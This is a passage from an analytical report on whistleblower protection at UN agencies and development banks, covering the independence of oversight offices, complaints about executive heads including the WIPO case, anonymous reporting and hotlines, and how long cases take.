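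The Asian Development Bank was the only bank to give Feinstein unpublished data, though it later ignored her requests for updates. From 2011 to 2017, 53 people and firms asked it to protect their identities, about half from outside the bank. Requests rose from six in 2011 to twelve in 2015, then fell to seven in each of the next two years. These figures are uncertain, because Feinstein's text gives ten requests for 2017 and her table gives seven.

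The bank's count of no substantiated retaliation also depends heavily on definitions. It ruled that two of the six complainants were not whistleblowers under its policy, and that a third had complained about something that happened before that person's report. It settled a fourth complaint to the whistleblower's satisfaction, partly by moving the person to another job, but did not count the case as substantiated retaliation.

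At the Inter-American Development Bank, both whistleblowers whose cases reached judgment won at least part of their claims. But 20 of the 108 cases had been settled or withdrawn, or had no judgment online, and any of them could have involved whistleblowing. The bank's settlements are confidential. So few known whistleblower cases could mean that retaliation was rare, that the bank settled most complaints, or that few people thought a tribunal case was worth bringing. Feinstein's measures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

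The Islamic Development Bank published nothing about how it resolved whistleblower claims, so Feinstein could judge only its policy, which dated from December 2011. She thought the policy was relatively good, and in some respects more protective than those of other regional banks. But it covered only fraud and corruption, and its definition of retaliation was confusing because it included "inappropriate performance appraisals" but excluded performance evaluations.

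Feinstein found the World Bank the most transparent of the five, because of what its tribunal published. She counted three wins in eight whistleblower cases, or 37 percent, but by her own summaries only one was plainly a win for a whistleblower. In that case, the tribunal ruled that two employees were entitled to protection after they gave a board member's travel plans to an Argentine newspaper. In another, it found too little evidence of retaliation, and the applicant won on other grounds. In the third, the bank had delayed a reference letter because a consultant had used its internal dispute system, which is not the same as reporting misconduct.

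Some of Feinstein's comparisons also contradict each other. She praised the Asian bank for protecting staff who refused to break the law, then wrote that only the World Bank did so. She wrote that only the African bank offered alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration or mediation, then credited the World Bank with it too. Her findings on which banks published data are more reliable than her rankings of their rules.

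The five-bank assessment does not update the 2004 scores either, because it gave no scores. It also added the African and Islamic banks and left out the EBRD, so only three banks appear in both.

### How GAP's method differed from the JIU's

The JIU's inspectors could demand documents, which gave them a great advantage over GAP, which had to ask. By the time Feinstein asked, two of the five banks gave her nothing. GAP's evidence is therefore thinnest for the least open banks. When a bank did not respond, outsiders could not check whether it kept its promises, which is a serious fault in a policy that promised public reports. The lack of a response does not show that the bank treated whistleblowers badly.

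GAP's 2004 study gave the banks a better right of reply than one might expect. GAP sent each bank its checklist several months before drafting the reports, so the banks could object to the tests before GAP applied them. It later sent them the drafts too. The JIU, by contrast, settled its criteria before it sent out any ratings. But the JIU was much more open about the results, publishing its reasons when it refused to change a mark. Devine did not tell the Senate what the banks had said or whether GAP had changed anything. Feinstein asked the banks for data but did not mention giving them a draft.

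The JIU and GAP also used different criteria. The JIU assessed clarity under a separate heading and had no indicator for compensation, while seven of GAP's 20 requirements in 2006 covered legal tests and relief. A short, well-written policy with good reporting channels could do well with the JIU but fail GAP's review because the bank's president made the final decision on internal appeals. No organization appears in both sets of grades, so it is impossible to tell how much the two methods would disagree about the same policy.

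GAP's advocacy affects its evidence in several ways. It lobbied for the US law that it then applied. Its lawyers represented the whistleblower in one of the two Inter-American cases that Feinstein counted. It also says that it helped to draft the African bank's policy, which Feinstein later praised for covering misconduct without loopholes. Even so, her criticism of the bank's secrecy is among the harshest in her report.

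Other reviewers reached some of the same conclusions. The World Bank commissioned Robert Vaughn, a law professor, to recommend changes to its policy, but at first did not release his report. GAP leaked it in February 2006. According to *World Bank Slammed for Retreating on Whistleblower Protections* (Mekay, 2006), Vaughn called on the bank to end a culture of intimidating whistleblowers and to make reporting easier. Because the bank commissioned the report, its agreement with GAP gives GAP's conclusions some support, although Vaughn had also co-written a model whistleblower law on which GAP worked.

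The US Treasury, which had to report to Congress on the banks' reforms, was less critical. GAP complained that the Treasury had been "satisfied with too little", according to IPS's *US Treasury Gives Int’l Banks “Free Ride”* (2005). Devine and colleagues objected in particular that the Treasury gave the African bank and the EBRD credit for policies they had promised but not yet adopted.

### The banks' replies and the present policies

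The UN organizations answered the JIU's marks point by point, but no bank appears to have done the same with GAP's grades. Nearly all the banks' representatives told GAP in 2004 that they were interested in improving their policies. The Asian Development Bank asked for comments on a draft of its 2009 policy and adopted some of GAP's suggestions. However, it also removed a clause that would have protected people whom a manager had mistaken for whistleblowers.

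The EBRD came closest to defending itself. In 2005 it had no separate whistleblower policy and relied on three related procedures. Its chief compliance officer told the board that these amounted to a viable system but also recommended improvements, according to testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-167*. Devine and colleagues replied that it was not credible to infer protection from a combination of procedures. The bank's hotline received no reports of corruption or misconduct in 2004, and its online inbox received only about one complaint a month.

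The World Bank's vice president for human resources said in 2008 that its new policy sent an "unambiguous message" against retaliation. The bank did not respond when IPS asked in 2011 about GAP's claim that little had changed in practice.

The 2004 scores are now only of historical interest. The World Bank, the Asian bank and the Inter-American bank have replaced the rules that GAP scored, and the EBRD was about to review its own in 2005. When Feinstein wrote, the Asian bank's policy dated from June 2017, the World Bank's from March 2018 and the Islamic bank's from 2011. Any of these may have changed since 2019, so anyone planning to report misconduct at one of the banks would do well to get the current text from that bank before relying on GAP's description.

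## Who could investigate the people in charge?

In most UN organizations, the heads of ethics, oversight and human resources all reported to the executive head. A complaint about the executive head could therefore go through a well-designed channel and still end up with someone who worked for that person.

### The tests of independence

Cronin and Afifi defined independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do a job without bias. An office is operationally independent if its head has full discretion over its work, can start, carry out and report on any action the mandate requires, and can get all the information needed. The inspectors looked at the terms on which each office's head held the post, because a rulebook does not show independence directly. They applied four tests to heads of ethics, six to heads of oversight and five to ombudsmen, using data the organizations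 supplied.

The JIU soon returned to the subject in *Review of the state of the investigation function* (Roscher, 2020). That review used 14 indicators, most of them about the head of oversight, and relied largely on the organizations' charters and policies. The table compares the two reviews on five tests they shared.

| What the rules should provide for the head of oversight | Organizations that fell short, end of 2017 | Organizations that fell short, 2020 |
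|---|---|---|
| A term limit | 11 of 21 | 8 of 20 |
| The governing body's consent to the appointment | 8 of 21 | 13 of 20 |
| Consultation of the governing body before removal | 5 of 21 | 10 of 20 |
| Power to open an investigation without the executive head's approval | 3 | The same 3 |
| An annual report presented to the governing body | 1 | The same 1 |

The second column of figures leaves out UNAIDS, because WHO provides its oversight.

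The inspectors wanted term limits because someone who stays for decades forms friendships and loyalties that can affect their judgment. At the end of 2017, 45 percent of ethics officers had no limit, compared with fewer than one in five ombudsmen. But a limit does not help much if the executive head can renew the term, because an oversight head who wants a second term has a reason to avoid trouble during the first. Roscher recommended a single term of five to seven years, with no later job in the same organization. In 2020 only five organizations had a non-renewable term. Some interviewees warned that good candidates might prefer a permanent post, or start looking for their next job halfway through, but Roscher thought the gain in independence was worth it.

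Consent matters because an executive head acting alone can appoint a compliant investigator, or end an awkward inquiry by dismissing the investigator. These safeguards look weaker in the table's later review, probably because organizations overstated them in their own answers in 2017, not because they weakened them afterwards. In 2017 eight UN funds and programmes, including UNICEF and UNHCR, appeared to give their governing bodies a say in the appointment, but Roscher found that only one of the eight, the World Food Programme, did.

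The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the ITU and the Universal Postal Union failed the test on opening investigations because they required the executive head's approval. ICAO required it for general investigations but not for those into retaliation. An executive head who can refuse approval can stop a case before anyone gathers evidence, and the member states may never learn of it.

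An annual report shows member states what the oversight office has been doing and lets the head of that office address someone other than the executive head. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) was the only organization whose oversight report was not presented to the governing body. But an oversight head who meets obstruction may need to reach the governing body before the next annual report. In 2020 the charters of 11 organizations, among them UNICEF, the ILO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), did not give the oversight head unrestricted access to the governing body.

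Four ethics officers held a second job. The FAO's ethics officer was also the ombudsman, and the IMO's was also the head of oversight. The ILO's also worked on gender equality, and the one at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) also coordinated security. Staff seeking advice had to decide which role they wanted the officer to act in, and some of the officers said they had too many duties. At the IMO, the same person oversaw both the screening and the investigation of retaliation complaints, which removed a second opinion. The inspectors preferred that small organizations share an ethics officer, as the ITU and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) did.

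Only the UN Population Fund and WIPO passed every test for all three posts. The Population Fund's pass is doubtful, because Roscher found that its governing body had no role in appointing the head of oversight. The test on reporting lines was also fairly lenient for ethics officers, who passed if they answered to the executive head. A pass therefore showed some independence from middle managers but none from the executive head.

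Roscher called full independence an aspiration, because an internal office always depends on its organization for money and staff. In 2011 the JIU proposed a single investigation unit for the whole UN system, but the organizations strongly resisted. Even that unit might not have been fully independent, depending on who funded it and to whom it reported. Roscher later examined the ethics offices in *Review of the ethics function in the United Nations system* (2021).

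### Complaints about an executive head

The Secretary-General appoints the executive heads of the UN's funds and programmes, so they have a superior who can order an investigation and start disciplinary proceedings. In the specialized agencies, such as WHO and the ILO, member states choose the executive head, whose only superior is a body of governments.

At the end of 2017, only UNHCR, WIPO and UNRWA had explicit, independent channels for complaints about both the executive head and the head of oversight. Complaints about the heads of UNHCR and UNRWA went to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN Secretariat's investigators. WIPO's rules required its oversight office to inform an independent oversight committee and seek its advice. The ILO had a partial channel, through which staff could report fraud by the director-general to the chair of the governing body. Elsewhere,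 most ethics and oversight officials told the inspectors that they would not know how to handle such a complaint.

UNHCR's arrangement was the most developed. A formal agreement requires its oversight office to send OIOS, within ten working days, any misconduct or retaliation case in which the office has a conflict of interest. The agreement covers the executive head, senior staff, and anyone else whose case would put the office in a difficult position. The deadline is useful because an office with a conflict of interest has a reason to delay, but the agreement still relies on that office to pass the complaint on.

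Twenty of the 23 policies allowed outside referral of retaliation cases, but in most of them the ethics office could only recommend it to the executive head. At the IMO, the executive head decided whether a conflict of interest existed. These arrangements work when the accused is a department director, but not when it is the executive head. For misconduct cases, Cronin and Afifi could confirm explicit conflict-of-interest rules only at UNRWA, WIPO and, through its agreement, UNHCR.

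The inspectors addressed two of their 11 recommendations to governing bodies. In Recommendation 1, they asked these bodies to set up proper channels by 2020 for complaints about executive heads and others with a conflict of interest. They suggested that an oversight committee, a group of experts who advise on audit and investigations, could receive the complaint, send it to outside investigators and help decide on discipline and protection. In Recommendation 4, they asked governing bodies to ensure that the independence of the ethics, oversight and ombudsman posts was clearly defined, and to receive regular reports from the people who hold them.

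The first proposal depends on having a suitable oversight committee. According to Roscher, six UN bodies, including the IAEA and the IMO, had no such committee in 2020. The committees of seven others, including UNICEF and UNESCO, did not meet the criteria for independence. A committee that advises the executive head is poorly placed to judge a complaint about that person.

Two years after the first review, Roscher found the specialized agencies' rules on executive heads unsatisfactory. Six agencies had at least part of a procedure.

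| Agency | Who assesses the complaint | Who decides whether to investigate | Who investigates | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Its oversight office | The Council | The JIU or another UN body's investigators | The Council |
| ITU | The chair of the Council or of the oversight committee | The chair of the Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| UNIDO | Its oversight office | Unclear | Not specified | Not specified |
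| Universal Postal Union | The chair of the Council | The chair, after consulting members | The Council | The Council |
| WIPO | The head of oversight or outside investigators | The head of oversight or outside investigators | Outside investigators | No procedure |
| WMO | The president of its Congress | The president of its Congress | The Executive Council | The Executive Council |

The IMO's procedure is the most complete, although an office that reports to the accused makes the first assessment. The Postal Union and the WMO avoid that problem by giving the whole case to member states' representatives, who may have no training in investigation and may have voted for the person they are investigating.

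The funds and programmes had gaps too. At the UN Development Programme, the director of the audit and investigation office assessed complaints about the programme's head. Roscher saw this as a conflict of interest and asked the programme to align its procedure with the Secretariat's rules.

Roscher recommended that governing bodies adopt formal procedures for investigating executive heads by the end of 2021, and endorsed a draft by the UN system's investigators of what the procedures should include. The draft calls for an outside body to investigate, and for written rules on how the governing body should reach its conclusions. An FAO committee that considered the recommendation wanted to avoid, as far as possible, creating new bodies or amending the organization's basic texts.

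### The complaints against WIPO's director-general

WIPO had already faced such a case. *WIPO Members Work To Toughen Up Procedures For Investigations Of High-Level Officials* (New, 2016) described two main allegations against Francis Gurry, WIPO's director-general. The first was that he had been involved in testing employees' DNA without their knowledge to find out who had sent him anonymous threatening letters. The second was that he had steered a contract to a company that charged significantly more than a competitor and had scored slightly lower in the selection. Gurry wrote a nine-page letter about the possible motives of one accuser, James Pooley.

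Pooley made his accusations in April 2014. He was the most senior American official at WIPO, and his accusations led to the investigation, according to Fox News' *Autocratic UN agency head broke rules with sensitive cybersecurity contract award*. OIOS received a request to investigate only on 29 April 2015, after WIPO's oversight committee recommended it, Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Member States Seek Details Of UN Investigation On Alleged Misconduct* (2016) reported.

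The final report reached WIPO in March 2016. Under WIPO's oversight charter, it went to the chairs of the General Assembly and the Coordination Committee, both made up of member states, "for any action deemed appropriate". In August the two chairs decided to close the case with no further action. They had consulted member states, the oversight committee and WIPO's legal counsel, whose office reported to the person under investigation.

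Member states still did not have copies of the report. Ambassadors could read it only after signing confidentiality agreements and handing over their phones, and some refused. WIPO's (2016) record of a special meeting in September shows that those who had read it disagreed about its contents. Pakistan's delegation said that OIOS had found a breach of procurement rules, and that questions about the DNA samples remained open because the investigators had not received enough cooperation. Mongolia's delegation saw no evidence of anything unlawful or irregular in either matter. According to Intellectual Property Watch, a summary by one of the chairs indicated that OIOS had cleared Gurry of the DNA allegation.

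Thirteen states, led by the United States, complained that WIPO had taken too long to refer the matter outside and to show them the report. Singapore replied that the chairs had followed rules for which all the members were responsible. Both points seem fair. Germany objected that every internal channel for reporting retaliation, including the ethics office, answered to Gurry. The JIU's test of reporting lines later missed this weakness.

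The post of head of oversight was also vacant for most of this time, from May 2015, and an acting director was in charge. Under the rules, Gurry himself nominated the new head, but the oversight committee and the member states had to endorse his choice. They did so in October 2016, for a non-renewable six-year term (WIPO, 2016). The Coordination Committee ended its discussion of the complaints in the same session. WIPO announced that the decision was unanimous and that work on its procurement, oversight and whistleblower rules would continue.

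WIPO's rules brought in outside investigators, which few other agencies' rules would have done, but they did not ensure a prompt referral or a reasoned final decision. The closure may have been correct, but without a published explanation that addressed the findings, outsiders had little way to judge. Member states amended the oversight charter days later, and in 2018 the JIU gave WIPO full marks for its rules on complaints about leaders. Yet in 2020 Roscher found that WIPO still had no procedure for how the governing body should reach its conclusions, the stage at which the dispute over Gurry had arisen.

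Cronin and Afifi described at least one organization whose governing body stepped in over allegations against its head only after media attention. They did not name the organization, but it may have been WIPO. No investigation that found misconduct by an executive head led to disciplinary action between 2012 and 2016. A few heads of oversight left their posts after allegations that included harassment and breaches of confidentiality, some of them by resigning.

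### Going outside the organization

Staff who distrust every internal channel may want to go to the police, a government or a journalist. Eighteen of the 23 policies protected this in some circumstances. The disclosure had to be necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health or safety, substantial damage to the organization's operations, or a violation of national or international law. The person also needed a good reason for not using the internal channels:

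- fear for their own safety or their family's
- an expectation of retaliation at work
- a belief that someone would conceal or destroy the evidence
- a belief that the organization would do nothing, or its failure to act within a set time

They could not accept payment for the disclosure.

These conditions leave a lot to the whistleblower's judgment. The procurement officer in the earlier example might go to the police because the director seems likely to delete emails. If the organization later decides that this fear was unreasonable, the officer may lose protection. The condition about a set time is easier to prove, but only if the officer can find out whether anyone has acted.

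The policies of the FAO, ICAO, the ILO, the ITU and UNIDO did not provide for outside disclosure. Staff there were also subject to the UN system's standards of conduct, which say it is improper to "air personal grievances or criticize their organizations in public". The UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression warned that ethics offices discourage people from reporting serious misconduct when they rely on this sentence. WHO and UNAIDS addressed the conflict by stating that a disclosure under the policy does not breach a staff member's duty of discretion.

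Some of the 18 policies tightly limited where staff could report. The UN Development Programme permitted reports to local authorities only in a compelling emergency or danger, and staff then had to tell its legal office immediately. The UN Population Fund and UNICEF preferred that people report to OIOS, which is outside their own management. UN Women told staff to report preferably to its own executive director, which does not help someone whose complaint is about the executive director.

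## Could people report without being identified?

A person can report misconduct inside an organization confidentially or anonymously. In a confidential report, they give their name, and the recipient promises not to disclose it without their consent. An anonymous report comes by phone, in an unsigned letter or from a masked email account, so the recipient never learns the name.

### What each kind of report protects against

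Confidentiality would protect the procurement officer in the earlier example from the director only as long as the investigators kept the officer's identity secret. An anonymous report would not depend on their discretion, but they could not ask the officer questions unless the officer left a way to get in touch.

Anonymity also makes it harder to get protection later. A retaliation complaint normally has to identify a protected activity, and Cronin and Afifi pointed out that an organization can hardly protect someone whose identity it does not know. If a director guesses which officer sent an anonymous report and retaliates, the officer has to come forward and show that they wrote it.

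Both methods hide only the reporter's name. If only three people saw all the bids for the water pumps, the director can use the report's content to narrow the suspects to those three.

Some of the senior managers and ethics, oversight and human resources staff whom the inspectors interviewed did not clearly understand the difference between anonymous and confidential reports. The policies may have contributed, since several provided for only one kind. The confusion can do harm because an official who promises anonymity but writes down the caller's name has offered only confidentiality, which somebody else can break. The inspectors wanted future policies to define both terms.

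### What the policies allowed

Fourteen of the 23 policies got full marks on indicator 1.3, which required them to allow both kinds of reporting. The other nine fell short in different ways.

| Organization | Confidential reporting | Anonymous reporting |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO, ILO, IMO, UNICEF, Universal Postal Union, World Tourism Organization | Allowed | No explicit provision |
| UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Only for retaliation complaints | Allowed |
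| UN Office for Project Services | No explicit provision | Allowed |
| ITU | Not guaranteed | Not accepted |

The ITU offered the least protection. It did not accept anonymous reports, and its policy did not require it to protect the identity of people who gave their names.

Organizations were often more open to anonymous reports than their written policies indicated. Only the ITU and the IMO refused such reports, so the other five organizations in the first row accepted them, but employees could not have learned this from the policies.

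Some organizations that received full marks still restricted anonymous reporting. The World Food Programme and the World Meteorological Organization did not accept anonymous reports of workplace harassment or abuse of authority. This restriction makes some sense for harassment, because investigators usually need the account of the person who suffered it. It is harder to justify for abuse of authority, where the accused has power over the person reporting. UNRWA accepted anonymous reports but warned that it might not act on information it could not corroborate.

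### Practices that the inspectors praised

WHO gave anonymous reporters a reference number for following up with the office responsible, and the inspectors thought other organizations should do the same. The number addresses the main weakness of anonymous reporting by letting people add details or ask about progress without giving a name. It might also help someone who later suffers retaliation prove they made the report.

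The inspectors also praised WHO and UNIDO for setting out in detail when they could waive confidentiality. An organization may be unable to keep an unconditional promise of confidentiality, for example if it refers a case to the police or needs the whistleblower's testimony. Someone who knows the exceptions in advance can decide to report anonymously instead.

At the FAO, oversight staff who broke the confidentiality rules for whistleblowers faced disciplinary action. Enforcing the rules this way would probably require someone outside the oversight office to investigate any leak.

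### Hotlines and languages

Only one of the 23 policies required a hotline, though hotlines were common in the large organizations by 2018. UNDP, UN Women, UNAIDS, WHO and the Universal Postal Union used outside contractors to take anonymous reports. WHO's contractor accepted reports by phone, email and online form. People could give the contractor their names and remain anonymous to WHO, because its contract prohibited it from sharing their identities with WHO without permission.

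UNDP's contractor had operators on duty around the clock. People could report by phone in more than 100 languages, with interpreters, and the oversight office received a written transcript. UNDP's online system offered 45 languages.

Language also affects anonymity, because someone who needs a colleague to translate a report has to reveal it to that colleague. The inspectors wanted reporting forms in every working language, and staff who could answer questions in those languages. Even then, an organization may not cover the language of a local driver or warehouse clerk.

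Cronin and Afifi did not think outside operators were essential, because small organizations may not be able to afford them. They also gave an example of misleading call figures. The International Monetary Fund's outside hotline received 20 percent more calls in 2016 than in 2015, but the most common complaint was about email scams by people posing as the Fund's staff.

In Recommendation 8, the inspectors asked executive heads to have anonymous reporting channels running by 2020 in all working languages. They wanted the channels open to suppliers and aid recipients as well as personnel, and they wanted organizations to write the channels into their policies and publicize them.

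The organizations supported this but warned that anonymous complaints are often harder to prove before the UN's tribunals, according to comments that the UN Joint Inspection Unit published with its reply. That is a good reason not to fire anyone based on an unsigned letter alone, but a weaker reason to refuse the letter, since it may lead investigators to bids, invoices and emails that prove the case without the author's help.

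### Where confidentiality failed

Just under half of the 17 personnel cases came from field offices, and most of those involved national staff. Everyone in the field cases said it was hard to keep anything confidential in a small office. Most reported a breach of confidentiality that had exposed them to retaliation or made it worse.

These cases involve at most eight people and give only their side, so they do not show how common breaches are. Breaches are plausible, though, because colleagues in a small office may notice an investigator's visit and work out who has been talking.

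In field cases that concerned the head of the office, staff reported elsewhere, for example anonymously to an oversight office or to an official of another UN body in the country. Most needed someone to intervene on their behalf. The inspectors urged the Secretary-General to set up procedures for field staff to report to the senior UN official in the country, even if that official worked for a different organization. Some of these officials had already helped voluntarily, but they had no formal access to another agency's complaint system.

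Confidentiality can also fail at headquarters. In one case, a staff member came under pressure to reveal confidential sources so that the executive head could deal with the allegations "more directly". If an executive head can demand names, people have much less reason to trust an investigator's promise of confidentiality.

The inspectors' interviews led to a dispute about confidentiality. The organizations complained that the review had given significant weight to self-described whistleblowers whose claims, "after detailed and extensive review", had proved to have no merit. The UN Joint Inspection Unit objected that this implied it had told the organizations who these people were, which it strongly denied. The organizations had no basis for dismissing these people's claims unless they knew whom the inspectors had interviewed. If they had worked that out, perhaps because their own ethics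 offices had passed on the invitations, the inspectors' precautions had not been enough.

### Malicious and uncheckable reports

Some organizations, especially small ones with limited resources, told the JIU they were particularly concerned about malicious reports. A false accusation can damage an innocent person's reputation and take up months of an investigator's time. Anonymity makes false accusations easier to make because the accuser faces little risk.

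The oversight and ethics officials whom the inspectors interviewed knew of very few substantiated cases of malicious reporting. Most oversight officials did not consider it a significant problem. Some leaders did, possibly because they remembered a few cases that involved accusations against senior managers or took a lot of time. The officials said malicious reports mostly came in anonymous emails and letters.

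This evidence is only moderately reassuring. The inspectors gave no count of malicious reports, and malice is difficult to prove when the reporter is unknown, so the number of substantiated cases probably understates the true number. But even if nearly all malicious reports are anonymous, they may be only a small share of anonymous reports. Fewer than one in twenty of the survey respondents who had reported misconduct did so anonymously, which limits the scale of the problem.

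Twenty of the 23 policies warned against malicious reporting, and 18 of those treated it as misconduct that could lead to discipline. The FAO, UNRWA and the World Food Programme only required people to report in good faith. Cronin and Afifi wanted oversight offices to investigate people who appeared to have made malicious complaints, to make clear that such complaints could lead to discipline.

How carefully the organization defines malice partly determines whether such a message deters honest people. The inspectors defined a malicious report as one made without reasonable suspicion or any evidence, with the sole intention of doing harm. But their list of possible reasons for malicious reporting includes misunderstanding what one saw, which is an honest mistake. An angry manager could also confuse honest mistakes with malice, so an employee with a reasonable but incomplete case might decide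 to say nothing.

There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. Fear of being accused of malice was not among the six main reasons for staying silent in the JIU's survey, but it may not have been one of the answer choices.

Punishing malicious reports is also difficult when people can report anonymously. To discipline the author of an anonymous letter, investigators would first have to identify that person, and news of the search could deter others from reporting. If investigators do not search, they can punish only people who gave their names, who seem to make few of the malicious reports. A safer rule would punish only statements that the person knew to be false, and let investigators screen out anonymous reports that contain nothing they can check.

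### Confidentiality and gag orders at the banks

In GAP's assessment of five development banks, Feinstein called the Asian Development Bank's confidentiality protection "the international gold standard" and described the African Development Bank's as best practice.

The Asian bank's figures are mildly encouraging. In 2014, three people inside the bank and six outside it asked for their identities to be protected when they reported misconduct. The bank finished its inquiries into eight of the nine complaints without hearing of any retaliation against those who made them. This is a small sample from the bank's own records, and some people who suffer retaliation do not report it.

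The African bank's one published whistleblower case shows how confidentiality can complicate protection. An employee of a bank-funded project said he had lost his job shortly after reporting fraud to bank staff. The bank's integrity department asked the project's managers to reinstate him temporarily. They replied that they had not known he was a whistleblower and had dismissed him for hiding a previous dismissal. Managers cannot retaliate for a report they know nothing about, but when an organization keeps a whistleblower's name secret, they can also plausibly claim not to have known. The managers may have learned from the reinstatement request that he had made the report. The department decided that the dismissal was flawed and probably connected to his complaint.

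Feinstein criticized both banks for not banning gag orders, which are instructions or contract terms that forbid someone from speaking. Of the five banks, only the World Bank had a rule that stopped gag orders from overriding a whistleblower's right to disclose misconduct.

Confidentiality benefits the person who made a report by restricting what the recipient can reveal, whereas a gag order restricts the person who made the report and may benefit only the organization. Unless gag orders are banned, a bank could offer a whistleblower a settlement on condition that they never mention the fraud again. Asking for silence can be justified while investigators secure evidence, but rarely after the investigation ends.

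### UN hotlines in 2025 and 2026

The ITU has since reversed its position on anonymous reports. A service order (ITU, 2025) lets people report misconduct anonymously to the oversight unit, including through a secure external hotline. They can also email anonymous complaints of retaliation to the ethics office. The JIU had doubted that organizations could handle most such complaints. The ethics office can give advice or notice a pattern without knowing who complained, but it will probably need a name before it can reverse a dismissal.

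In July 2023, WHO replaced the policy that the JIU had rated, but it still accepts anonymous reports through its hotline. According to WHO's *Integrity hotline*, a web page for people who want to report, WHO waives confidentiality only with the person's express consent. Anonymous reporters can enter an email address, which WHO never sees, so that the system can notify them when investigators post a question on the hotline. WHO warns that an investigation is more complex and less likely to succeed if investigators have no way to contact the reporter.

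Large hotlines also attract many irrelevant messages. UNDP's *Annual report of the Office of Audit and Investigations* (2026) counts 1,659 communications in 2025, of which only 457 (28 percent) were cases the office could act on. The rest were spam, scams or general grievances. The total includes both named and anonymous messages, so it does not show that anonymous reports are less useful. People can still report anonymously to UNDP through a multilingual web form or a telephone hotline run by an independent company.

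The volume is far greater at the UN refugee agency, which received about 100,000 communications in 2025 and registered 1,816 misconduct complaints (UNHCR, 2026). It closed 37 percent of those complaints after a first assessment and referred nearly half to other offices or outside bodies.

UNHCR's *Report on activities of the Inspector General’s Office* (2025) describes a relaunched helpline that is open at all hours, accepts anonymous reports and feeds directly into the office's case management system. To cope with the volume of complaints, the agency has begun to use artificial intelligence to sort them. The office was also losing about a quarter of its capacity to budget cuts, so it had little choice but to automate some of the work. The software could set aside a genuine report, and someone who reported anonymously and left no contact details would have no easy way to find out.

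Even a well-run helpline protects only the person who makes the first report, and investigators usually also need witnesses. Between July 2024 and June 2025, UNHCR closed 16 investigations because continuing would have endangered witnesses or victims, and decided not to open some others.

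## How long did cases take, and were they recorded?

Most UN organizations had written deadlines for retaliation complaints by the end of 2017. Cronin and Afifi compared those deadlines with actual durations only in the 17 personnel cases. They published case counts for the whole UN system, but not dates, and many of the counts were incomplete.

### The deadlines

Twenty-two of the 23 policies set a time limit for the first screening of a retaliation complaint. UNRWA's policy had no such limit because it did not provide for a separate screening. Most organizations also set a time limit for the investigation that followed.

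| Step | Time limit | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 15 calendar days | ICAO |
| Screening | 30 calendar days | UN Secretariat, Universal Postal Union |
| Screening | 30 working days | WIPO |
| Screening | 45 days | 16 organizations |
| Screening | 90 working days | UNAIDS, WHO |
| Investigation | 30 calendar days | ICAO |
| Investigation | 45 days | UNRWA |
| Investigation | Two months | UNESCO |
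| Investigation | 85 days | UNIDO |
| Investigation | 90 days | IMO, UNICEF, Universal Postal Union |
| Investigation | 120 days | 11 organizations |

The IAEA promised only to finish investigations in the shortest time its resources allowed. UNHCR, the UN Office for Project Services and the World Tourism Organization set no time limit for investigations, and the ILO had no separate investigation stage.

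Under the most common limits, a complaint could take 165 days, or about five and a half months, to get through both steps. The executive head then had to decide what to do, and the JIU's indicator on time frames (4.3) did not require a deadline for that decision. Some policies did not specify whether the limits were in calendar or working days, and 45 working days is nine weeks.

The rules for misconduct reports were much less complete. The inspectors could not confirm time frames for 14 organizations. Four others (UNDP, the UN Population Fund, UNIDO and UNRWA) allowed six months for the whole process, without dividing it into steps. The FAO's guidelines set no deadline for the first review, requiring only that it be done in the "quickest manner reasonably possible". Only the World Food Programme and WIPO received full marks on this indicator. The World Food Programme allowed 45 days for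 the first review of a misconduct report and 120 days for the investigation, while WIPO allowed 30 working days and six months.

Complainants had deadlines too. UNDP set a time limit for going to the ethics office, but suspended it for up to 120 days if the person first tried to settle the matter through the ombudsman. Without a rule like this, someone who tries the informal route first may lose the right to make a formal complaint.

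### How long cases took

Organizations met their deadlines for retaliation complaints in only one of the 17 personnel cases. They missed some deadlines by months, and some reviews or investigations took several hundred days. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and some of the 17 people may not have made a formal retaliation complaint. But dates are easier to document than motives, and the inspectors built a timeline for each case partly from documents.

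Officials largely confirmed the problem. Some ethics and oversight staff called the time limits "aspirational" and blamed delays on a lack of staff or money. Some of the 17 suspected that senior managers had held up their cases or discouraged an investigation, and some oversight offices told the inspectors that such interference was not isolated. Hiring more investigators would not help much if a manager were blocking the case.

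Investigations at the UN Secretariat are still slow, though faster than they were. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) gives an average completion time of 11.4 months for the year to June 2025, almost four months less than before. The average age of a case was stable at 7.5 months. The office credits the improvement to changes in its structure and procedures. It made these changes while short of investigators, because hiring restrictions had kept it from filling most of the extra posts the General Assembly had approved.

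That average is a poor guide to how long retaliation cases took, because they made up only two of the 176 investigations that the office completed at the Secretariat, outside peacekeeping, in that period. The United Nations' *Documents and Resources*, a web page listing the Ethics Office's governing texts, still shows the 2017 retaliation policy as current. If the policy's time limits have not changed, a retaliation investigation should take no more than 120 days, about a third of the average for all cases.

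The office did far worse on investigations of sexual exploitation and abuse. In 2024 it finished 9 percent of them within six months, against a target of 80 percent. Several delegations expressed concern about its performance that year, according to a United Nations document (2025).

Demand is also rising at the first stage. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) reports 278 requests about protection against retaliation in 2025, up from 128 in 2021. These include requests for advice only, so formal complaints may not have grown as fast. Still, the office, which has only 12 posts, must answer more than twice as many of these requests as it did four years earlier.

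### Waiting while the accused is still in charge

Suppose the procurement officer in the earlier example complains of retaliation in early January and has a contract that ends on 31 March. An office that takes 45 working days will finish its screening in early March, which leaves a few weeks to suspend the decision not to renew the contract. Under the limit of 90 working days that WHO had in 2017, an office could meet its deadline and still not finish screening until May, when the officer would already be out of a job.

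Most policies offered interim protection only after a complaint had passed the screening, so until then the director could keep assigning the officer's work and writing the officer's appraisals. Many of the 17 said that the lack of news during an investigation made them vulnerable and anxious, and staff told the inspectors that missed deadlines made the stress worse. Most of the 17 were on administrative or sick leave during the investigation, and seven of those later resigned or did not have their contracts renewed. The inspectors could not separate the effects of delay from those of the retaliation itself.

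Delay can also end a case. At UNRWA, investigators dropped or never opened three retaliation investigations after the accused had left the agency. A slow investigation may therefore benefit a manager who expects to move to another post soon, but it also keeps an innocent manager working under suspicion for longer.

### Records that did not add up

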